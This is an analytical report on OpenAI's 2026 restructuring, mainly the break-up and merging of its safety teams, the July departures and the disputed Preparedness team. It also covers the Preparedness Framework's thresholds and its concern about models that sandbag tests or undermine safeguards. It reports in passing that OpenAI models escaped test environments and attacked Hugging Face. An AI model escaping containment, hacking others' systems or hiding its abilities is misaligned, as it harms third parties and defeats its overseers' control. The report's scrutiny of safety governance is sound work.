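In March OpenAI listed robotics among the areas that would receive resources from the projects it was closing. By November it had disbanded the separate robotics team, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). The researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, and the applied robotics and hardware teams moved to Greg Brockman's part of the company. OpenAI had registered a booth at a robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty.

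OpenAI said it made the change to speed up the work. At the start of 2026, its researchers expected to build robot software on world models like Sora, but they then found that GPT-6 Astra and other general models could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

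This weakens the case for continuing to fund the robotics research that OpenAI had left to the Sora team, because general models may work better. Simulated practice could still help a general model learn to control robotic hands.

OpenAI also wound down its first robotics team, in 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited a lack of robot data and a more efficient path to AGI. The company resumed robotics work in 2024 and worked with the robot maker Figure until February 2025. This time the researchers stayed on, and OpenAI is still developing a humanoid robot, which Altman wants to show publicly in 2027. Shao describes the general models as performing only "some robotic tasks" so far.

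Shao also points out that OpenAI was under pressure to cut its losses before a possible IPO. Moving researchers to another team saves little while they stay on the payroll. The larger saving would come from not training separate models for robots, which OpenAI would have welcomed with or without an IPO.

### The purchase of TBPN

Fidji Simo, who had told staff to drop side quests, announced OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a talk show about the technology industry, on 2 April 2026. Jordi Hays and John Coogan host the show for three hours every weekday.

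TBPN expected more than $30 million in advertising revenue in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026). OpenAI was then earning about $24 billion a year, so the show would have added roughly 0.1% to its revenue. If OpenAI paid $200 million, which is within the range the Financial Times gave, TBPN would need almost seven years of that advertising revenue to cover the price, before any costs.

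OpenAI evidently bought TBPN for something other than its revenue. Simo praised the show's audience and editorial instincts in a message to staff, which OpenAI (2026) published under the line "Accelerating the global conversation around AI". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reports that the show would answer to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose work includes the company's relations with governments. OpenAI promised TBPN editorial independence, but Fortune (2026) noted that few people on social media believed it. Fortune also suggested that the show might be closer to the company's main work than it looked. A company about to go public has an interest in how people talk about it, but nobody at OpenAI gave that as the reason for the purchase.

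### Whether "side quest" was a consistent criterion

None of these projects was simply renamed. Even Atlas, which came closest, left its users to move their own bookmarks.

| Project | What OpenAI did | Latest known status | Near-term revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Science | Dispersed the team | Work continues in other teams | Little |
| Prism | Stopped it | Closes on 1 January 2027 | None directly |
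| Atlas | Merged it | Functions now in ChatGPT | None directly |
| Adult mode | Delayed it indefinitely | No launch date in September 2026 | Small, according to investors |
| Pulse and health agents | Delayed them | Unclear | Unclear |
| Purchases in ChatGPT | Stopped them | Ended in March 2026 | Yes |
| Advertising | Delayed it, then resumed | $100 million annualised in March 2026 | Yes |
| Custom chips | Kept them | In development in August 2026 | None, but possible savings |
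| Consumer device | Kept it | In development in August 2026 | None |
| Robotics | Merged the team | Humanoid demonstration planned for 2027 | None |
| TBPN | Bought it | Part of OpenAI since April 2026 | About $30 million a year |

If "side quest" meant a project without near-term revenue, OpenAI was inconsistent about which ones it cut. It stopped handling purchases, which could have earned money fairly soon, but kept two projects with no near-term revenue, a device and a humanoid robot.

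The executive who defended buying TBPN offered a different test, whether a project drained computing resources. This test fits the decisions better. A talk show needs no AI chips, an unreleased device needs few, and custom chips add to the supply. But it doesn't explain the decisions on the adult mode, which would have run on the same models as any other ChatGPT conversation, or on purchases, since processing a payment takes almost no AI computing.

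Brockman's preference for one family of models and one assistant explains several of the remaining cases. OpenAI moved science, browsing and robotics closer to its general models once it thought those models could do the work, and a device could be another way to use the assistant. The adult mode is an exception, because it would have been a setting inside ChatGPT rather than a separate product. Its problems were age checks, illegal content and the company's reputation, which OpenAI would have faced even with plenty of chips and no other projects.

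## The Mission Alignment team and the merger of safety with research

OpenAI broke up two teams concerned with the long-term dangers of AI in 2024. That was more than a year before the code red and well before the draft S-1, so the 2026 streamlining can't have caused either decision. The two cases show how OpenAI treated such teams before a share sale was close, which helps in judging what happened to the safety teams in 2026.

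### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve this problem within four years for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike as the team's leaders. They planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, to help with alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

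According to the half-dozen people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Superalignment team never got close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra "flex" compute between budgets. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

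It is hard to call the team's small share a breach because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, the team got what OpenAI had promised for the first year, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, long before the bulk was due.

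Keeping the promise would have been expensive at first. On Friar's figures for 2023, a fifth of the chips corresponded to roughly $400 million a year in sales. The same chips would have been only about 2% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. (This is rough, because the compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not received.)

Internal politics also hurt the team. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to secure compute for the team. Five of them thought the compute shortage got worse after Altman's firing and return, while one said it had existed from the start.

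Sutskever formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Altman and Brockman replied that they wanted rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI gave similar reasoning when it merged safety with research two years later.

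Peter Salib, a law professor, took the resignations as strong evidence that OpenAI had abandoned safety. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) reasoned that OpenAI was the best place in the world to work on AI safety, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had stopped supporting them. This goes a little too far, since a researcher might leave because a rival seems better. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, moved to Anthropic that August, according to the newsletter Obsolete. But a preference for Anthropic does not reflect well on OpenAI, and Schulman was one of many who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone by then.

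OpenAI next dissolved its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, the senior adviser in charge, resigned. The team had worked on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and he didn't expect the company's leaders to disagree. He said he was leaving because he wanted more independence and the limits on what he could publish had "become too much".

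According to Brundage's farewell message, which Obsolete reproduces, the economic research team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. (Tom Cunningham left that team a year later with a similar complaint about publishing.) The others joined various teams, and Brundage was handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that people often talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021. Over time, she said, OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization", as NeuronFeed quotes her. According to Piedmont Exedra, OpenAI gave her the chance to look for another job at the company, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that building commercial AI products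 takes compute.

These changes can be explained without the IPO. Both teams ended as their leaders left, and one had been losing out on chips for months. Broader commercial pressure is harder to rule out. Obsolete points out that OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion when Brundage resigned, reportedly on condition that it restructure as a for-profit company. Investors therefore had leverage over OpenAI long before it considered an IPO, although Brundage didn't mention them among his reasons for leaving.

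### What the Mission Alignment team did

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. Reports published when the team closed disagree about its purpose. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described it as the company's internal unit for alignment research. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, gave both descriptions.

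Platformer's version is more likely to be right. Ropek relied on a job advertisement and a research blog from OpenAI's Alignment team, which seems to have been a different group despite the similar name. OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, five months after it broke up Mission Alignment, so technical alignment research continued. Mission Alignment had only about seven members, and it had taken over projects from a team that worked on policy and preparedness.

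Mission Alignment looks more like the successor to AGI Readiness than to Superalignment, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. OpenAI seems never to have published a list of the team's projects, so some members may have done technical work. If Platformer is right, though, OpenAI closed a small group that worked on whether the company was living up to its purpose, while readers of Ropek's article would have thought it had closed its alignment research.

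OpenAI dissolved the team by early February 2026. A spokesperson told Ropek that the members were doing similar work in other parts of the company but couldn't say which parts, and described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check whether the seven members are still doing the same work without knowing where they went.

Disbanding Mission Alignment saved too little to look like an early cut to side quests, even though it came between the code red and Simo's speech about them. OpenAI went on paying the team's seven members, and the team probably used very few chips. Unlike in the 2024 cases, the team's leader was staying. Achiam became "chief futurist", a new post in which he would study how the world changes in response to AI, working with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI.

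Achiam testified in the Musk trial that his job involved thinking about AI's side effects on society, the economy and security. He called the work "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", as quoted in TechYes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*. Brundage's team had covered much the same subject, but by the spring of 2026 OpenAI had one senior employee and a collaborator working on it. Within months, the senior employee was leaving too.

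### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 10 July, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had been head of safety systems since 2024. His work included evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, which was the Preparedness team's job.

Zeff, who wrote the WIRED report, had seen a memo in which Mark Chen said the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under her.

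Chen gave the pace of work as his reason. He wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter as a result, and that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Every release needs safety tests, and someone has to settle any disagreements over the results. Those disputes can end sooner if one person is in charge of both the researchers and the testers.

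But the memo takes the pace of releases as given. OpenAI could also have made coordination easier by releasing models less often, though that would have made it harder to catch Anthropic. Competition shortened the release cycle, and the shorter cycle became the reason for the merger. This is the clearest way commercial pressure reached the safety teams. Chen did not mention the IPO, and his explanation does not depend on it.

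Accounts differ on whether the merger or Heidecke's decision to leave came first. WIRED says he left after the reorganisation. The Next Web says the same in the body of its article, but its introduction says the reorganisation followed his exit. He may have left because the merger gave him a boss from research, or he may have already decided to go and Chen may have used the vacancy to simplify the structure. Heidecke has not publicly given a reason.

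The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement. By 18 August, the company was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", in a statement to The Next Web about the Preparedness team. The research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to her. Jain, who already knew the teams, had therefore filled Heidecke's post within about six weeks.

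The merger does not seem to have gone smoothly. In August, Axios relayed another WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". By then, OpenAI had discovered that some of those models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

### Four exits in one month

Heidecke was one of four people in safety or ethics posts who left in July.

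| Person | Last known role | Stated reason | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | No single incident; wanted to work on safe AI outside a major laboratory | None named |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | None | Saachi Jain |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Leader of AI safety teams | None | None named |
| Chloé Bakalar | AI ethics lead | None; declined to comment | None |

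Achiam, who had been at OpenAI for nearly nine years, told colleagues about his decision in the same week that Heidecke did. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises WIRED, he intended to keep working on safe AI. OpenAI did not say whether it would appoint another chief futurist. It had created the post for him, so it may have let the post lapse.

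Agarwal's exit drew the least attention but may have mattered more for decisions about models. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body in which OpenAI had consolidated its safety governance. It is unclear whether she still chaired the group when she left, or who took over.

Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025 after six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist. She left without a public announcement, and the news came out on 10 August. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* quotes a person familiar with her role as saying that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement. She had worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness.

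An OpenAI spokesperson responded that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams deal with it. Bakalar had also told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI company should depend on a single employee as its "moral centre". But her job at the time was to lead that work, and not depending on one ethicist is very different from having none. OpenAI's response also resembles what it had said about the Mission Alignment staff, and outsiders have to rely on the company's word in both cases.

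The timing of the four departures does not show why they happened. Fortune observes that Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the order of events is no evidence that he left because of the hack. All four people also left within two months of OpenAI announcing its draft S-1. An IPO could have made managers keener to simplify the organisation or made a safety post feel less influential, but none of the four has described either effect. Several commercial executives also left that summer, so the departures were not limited to safety staff.

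### Integrated and separate safety teams

Chen argues for the merger on the grounds that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A model picks up most of its behaviour in training. Safety staff who first see it a few weeks before release can ask for a delay or for filters that block certain answers, but by then it is late to change what the model has learned. Staff who work beside the researchers can notice that a reward is teaching the model to cheat and get the reward changed during training. They are also likely to understand the model better than outside reviewers would.

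The objection is about who makes the final decision. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* traces the reporting line from the safety teams through Glaese to Chen, whose main job is producing better models. Both managers above Jain are therefore responsible for the research behind any model she might want to delay. They may well agree with her, but when a deadline is close, they have more reason than an independent reviewer would to accept a doubtful test result. Jain's staff may also worry that objecting would hurt their careers.

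Chen's argument applies to fixing a model during training, while his critics are mostly worried about the decision to release it. A company could involve its safety researchers closely in training and still have someone else approve the launch. OpenAI has a version of this arrangement, since the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. The committee sits outside the research organisation, but it presumably learns about a model's dangers largely from people who now report to Glaese. It therefore matters a lot whether Jain can take an objection straight to the committee, and OpenAI's statements about the merger don't cover that.

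Separate safety teams have a poor record at OpenAI. Executives refused Superalignment's requests even though the team had a famous leader and a public promise of compute. Campbell testified that Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, so having a separate board did not stop a partner from bypassing its review. In December 2025, seven months before the merger, OpenAI's executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2.

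The older structure may not have been very independent either. The Next Web counts the July merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, though it doesn't identify the first. If that is right, Heidecke's teams had already lost at least some of the independence that critics are comparing the new arrangement with.

There is little evidence from after the merger. In early August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen its internal security, so the merged organisation can evidently hold a model back. But the Hugging Face attack was already public by then, and any management would have been under pressure to act, so the decision is weak evidence of whether Jain's teams could stop a launch on their own. Gizmodo was suspicious of the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, but conceded that there was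 no direct evidence that the company was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster. Better evidence would be how often safety staff asked for a delay before and after July, and how often they got one.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned that autumn and blamed the company's culture instead. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from his essay in The Atlantic, as reported by TechCrunch. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He had considered staying to fight for changes, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes".

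Robinson had hired a public relations firm, and he was describing his own part of the company. Still, his complaint about sprinting matches what Chen had told staff about shorter release cycles, and Chen had no reason to exaggerate the problem. Changing the reporting line would not give either of them more time. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. Robinson thought stronger outside incentives for safety were a large part of the answer.

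## The disputed break-up of the Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. The team, one of OpenAI's safety teams, tested whether new models could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and worked on ways to prevent it. Saachi Jain had been running the safety teams for about a month when the report was published.

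Both accounts agree that OpenAI still does preparedness work and has a different person in charge of each kind of risk. They disagree on whether those people still form a team, which is hard to judge without knowing what the team did and how much power it had.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

The team worked under a written policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI still linked to version 2, from April 2025. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

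| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training real help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
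| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

When a model reaches High in any of the three, OpenAI must apply stricter security to it. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have protections against misuse in place before it releases the model publicly. At Critical, the duties begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

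The policy turns a test result into a decision in five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using the best tools available. This approximates what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
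3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's safety and security committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

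Under this process, neither the people who run the tests nor the Safety Advisory Group can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders choose the group's members, can decide without it, and can accept whatever risk remains. The Next Web wrote that under the old structure "a named team owned that call", but under version 2 the call belonged to the chief executive. If OpenAI did break up the team, the change could have worsened the evidence he receives, but it didn't change his formal power.

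The original policy (OpenAI, December 2023) provided for a dedicated Preparedness team. Version 2 doesn't mention one. It gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the head of the safety organisation, the company's leaders and the board, but doesn't specify who carries out the tests. OpenAI could therefore dissolve the team without breaking its policy, as long as somebody still did its work.

Critics doubted the policy well before the dispute. A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company but concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

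The policy also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor.

### Three heads in less than three years

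Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. It told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety job at OpenAI who was "empowered at all".

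Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. Candela stepped down after about eight months, in spring 2025, and became what he called "an intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. He had helped prepare version 2 of the Framework, which OpenAI published shortly after Obsolete asked the company for comment on his exit.

At the time, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. This is relevant to the later dispute because the Financial Times reported much the same arrangement as a new development sixteen months later.

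Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, according to The Verge, which The Next Web cites. OpenAI moved him about five months later. It is unclear who, if anyone, held the post during the ten months before he arrived.

This history allows two explanations for the events of July 2026. OpenAI may have rebuilt a central team after Candela left, hired Scandinaro to lead it, and then taken it apart. Or the work may have remained spread across several teams, with Scandinaro coordinating it, in which case his move changed less than the word "disbanded" suggests. Hiring someone from a competitor to lead Preparedness makes more sense if there was a team to lead, but OpenAI could also have wanted someone to coordinate the scattered work.

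None of the three heads seems to have lasted a full year, and each moved to another job inside OpenAI. Two of the moves happened before the code red and more than a year before OpenAI announced its draft S-1. OpenAI was therefore already replacing heads of Preparedness when no share sale was close, so Scandinaro's move alone is poor evidence that the IPO was the reason.

Pressure to release models quickly had reached the team's work by the spring of 2025. The Financial Times reported that April that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was not very fair. But in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published the same month, OpenAI cited more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests that could keep up.

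Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, broadly welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Version 2 suggests such training mainly for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Limiting the training this way makes sense if outsiders can't retrain the other models, but it also removes a slow and expensive step from most launches.

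### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial

According to CTech's summary of the Financial Times article, OpenAI kept the preparedness work and divided areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks among existing teams. (The summary is detailed but mistakenly calls Denise Dresser, who ran revenue, the finance chief.) One source told the newspaper of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough, though it is not clear whether the source meant safety in particular.

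The Next Web also reports that Jan Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He wrote almost the same thing when he resigned in 2024, so this may be an old remark rather than a new comment on Preparedness.

Other outlets soon repeated the report. On 16 August, the OECD's incident monitor published an AI-generated entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which presented the break-up as fact. The entry carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

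An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget and The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

Both outlets responded on 18 August. Engadget apologised for "the inaccurate information" and now carries the denial in its headline. It said it "understands" that Scandinaro is no longer head of Preparedness and that this is the only change to the team. The Next Web put the denial above its original article and left the text unchanged. It admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

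Engadget's apology does not prove that the Financial Times was wrong, because Engadget was summarising the newspaper's reporting and had no sources of its own to check OpenAI's statement against. The Financial Times did its own reporting and, as of 18 August, was standing by the story. But OpenAI knows its own organisation better than any reporter does, and it made a specific denial that its employees could easily contradict if it were false.

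| Point | Financial Times, as other outlets relay it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro's post | Moved to work on self-improving AI | No longer head of Preparedness (Engadget, no source named) |
| Responsibility for each risk | Senior staff in existing teams | Separate research leaders under Jain |
| The Preparedness team | Disbanded at the end of July | Still exists |

Scandinaro now works on the risk that AI systems will improve themselves, with each version helping to build a better one. OpenAI has not disputed that this is his new subject. He may be the unnamed self-improvement leader the spokesperson mentioned, in which case he now oversees only one of the three risks he used to oversee.

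### What "disbanded" could mean

The spokesperson's statement doesn't quite answer the Financial Times's report. OpenAI could have leaders for three subjects and still have a Preparedness team, but one would also expect such leaders if it had divided the team by subject. The Financial Times could be right if "team" means a group with its own manager, staff and budget, but OpenAI could be right if it means everyone who does Preparedness work, wherever they sit in the company.

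Engadget's claim that Scandinaro's move was the only change is the most useful one in the dispute, but it has the least visible support. It goes further than the statement OpenAI let Engadget quote. If it is true, his former staff still work together and the newspaper made a serious mistake. But Engadget's word "understands" usually means that someone told the reporter on condition of not being quoted, and that person most likely worked for OpenAI.

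The group's name would matter little if someone still had the job of looking at all the risks together. Candela had that job, and Scandinaro presumably did too. OpenAI mentioned no successor in its statement. According to the spokesperson, the three research leaders report directly to Jain, who is also responsible for the rest of the safety organisation.

Some dangers in the *Preparedness Framework* don't belong to any one of the three subjects. OpenAI studies five "research categories", including whether a model can act for long periods without direction, whether it deliberately does badly on tests, and whether it undermines the safeguards around it. A model that hides its abilities could make both the cyber and biological tests unreliable. OpenAI warns that a model able to hack past the company's controls and act alone for a long time could compromise the company's ability to manage every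 other risk. OpenAI's own models showed roughly that combination of abilities when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

The spokesperson named leaders only for the three tracked risks. Someone may well be covering the other five, and Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are supposed to see results from every area. Still, The Next Web's concern that "no single team now holds the whole picture" is reasonable, and OpenAI didn't address it in its denial.

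Several other people who had dealt with the Framework changed jobs or left around the same time. Under the policy, the head of the safety organisation oversees the Framework in partnership with the Safety Advisory Group. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July. Sandhini Agarwal also left that month, though her one-year term on the advisory group may already have ended. Even if the Preparedness staff stayed together, they lost their own head and the head of safety systems within about a month.

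### Whether there were staff cuts

Engadget referred to "staff cuts" at OpenAI. It wrote that the company called them part of a "streamlining process" before the IPO, and that they followed a request from Altman to drop side quests. A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had dismissed the people who assessed catastrophic risks.

There is no good evidence that the change led to job losses. The Next Web, using the same Financial Times report, wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. CTech describes OpenAI moving duties between groups and mentions no dismissals. Scandinaro stayed at the company. Engadget kept its original wording when it added the correction, alongside the line that only the leadership had changed, and both can't be true of the Preparedness team.

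Some staff may have left quietly, as people often do after a reorganisation. Outsiders can't rule out that the Preparedness team shrank between June and September without knowing its size in both months. But "staff cuts" is a much stronger claim, and nothing else in the coverage supports it.

### Where "streamlining process" came from

The same sentence in Engadget's article is the main evidence that OpenAI itself tied the Preparedness change to the IPO. That sentence quotes only two words from OpenAI. The Next Web also wrote that the company "calls it a streamlining process", but it credited the phrase to Engadget, so it is not a separate source.

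Engadget was summarising a Financial Times article, so the phrase probably came from there and may have been about something else. CTech's summary suggests that the article also covered the departures of senior executives. If OpenAI was explaining those exits, Engadget attached the explanation to the wrong change, which would also account for the odd reference to staff cuts. This is a guess, and only the exact wording in the Financial Times would settle it.

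The connection to side quests is weaker still. Fidji Simo's speech about them came in March, about four months before the change to Preparedness. Engadget wrote that the change came "after" a request of that kind, but so did everything else OpenAI did that summer, so the timing doesn't establish a connection. The Next Web was more careful, writing that the restructuring answered whether safety counted as a side quest "by implication, rather than in words". That implication holds only if the break-up happened and OpenAI gave the work less importance afterwards.

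The closest earlier case is OpenAI for Science, which OpenAI also spread across other teams. The unit's head and a company spokesperson both openly described that change, and OpenAI had generally been open about closing or dispersing projects it considered secondary. Its flat denial about Preparedness suggests that it did not want the team seen as one of those projects, but it would have had reason to avoid that impression whether or not the team still existed.

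### Brockman's explanation

According to CTech, Greg Brockman gave safety rather than financial reasons for the change. He said that advances in OpenAI's technology required "more robust" safeguards, and that the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Mark Chen made a similar argument in July for putting the safety teams under the head of research.

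Brockman's words don't quite fit the claim that OpenAI changed only one person's job, because moving Scandinaro to a new subject would not by itself bring research and safety closer together. Brockman may have meant the wider reorganisation in July, of which Preparedness was a small part. But if he meant this change in particular, OpenAI's president was defending a restructuring that its spokesperson was playing down.

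Neither Brockman nor the spokesperson is quoted mentioning the share sale, side quests or costs. Axios used its own phrase, "pre-IPO refresh", in a 14 August article that was mainly about commercial executives and listed the safety departures as context. In the blog post on Dresser's replacement that Axios quotes, Brockman discussed changes in how OpenAI deploys its technology.

The IPO could have influenced the decision even if no one said so. A company preparing to sell shares might want fewer managers, or fewer senior people whose job is to find reasons for delay. But removing one layer of management would save very little, and the team had no formal power to delay anything. In August OpenAI also took on a much larger safety expense, new monitoring that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed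 for the work it covers. A company mainly trying to make its safety spending look smaller would not have done that, although the attack on Hugging Face had left OpenAI little choice.

The share sale gives OpenAI a reason to dispute the story, because potential investors would not like to read that it had closed its catastrophic-risk team just after its models attacked another company. That motive is a reason to be cautious about the denial, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI moved Scandinaro.

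### The Framework after the dispute

On the day of the corrections, OpenAI announced that it would also change the Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the Framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. In its own post, OpenAI used milder language, promising to "evolve" the policy and extend it to cover more of the training process.

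OpenAI had already made substantial changes to its 2023 Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In version 2, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, made self-improvement a separate category, and dropped the two levels below High. It also wrote that it expected to update the policy again before any model reached Critical.

That update did not come in time. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and still linked to the April 2025 policy. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI wanted structured safety documents before it continued any major run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. The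 company was still "working on a framework" for these documents.

OpenAI was still running the tests about a week after the reported break-up, and it found the results serious enough to act on. So if it did disband the team, it kept enough of the expertise to make the Framework's most important finding so far. But staff may have prepared much of that work before the end of July, so it is too early to judge from Astra how well a divided team would handle the next model.

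OpenAI's posts also give little evidence that the team survived. In a long post on 18 August, OpenAI described the safety, security and research teams that receive an alert when a model behaves suspiciously, but it did not mention a Preparedness team. It told reporters the same day that it still had one. The omission may mean nothing, since the post was about monitoring and the team's job was testing.

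OpenAI also has outside obligations. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. After telling regulators this in the spring, OpenAI would have found it hard to stop the testing in the summer, whatever it did with the team.

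### What would settle the dispute

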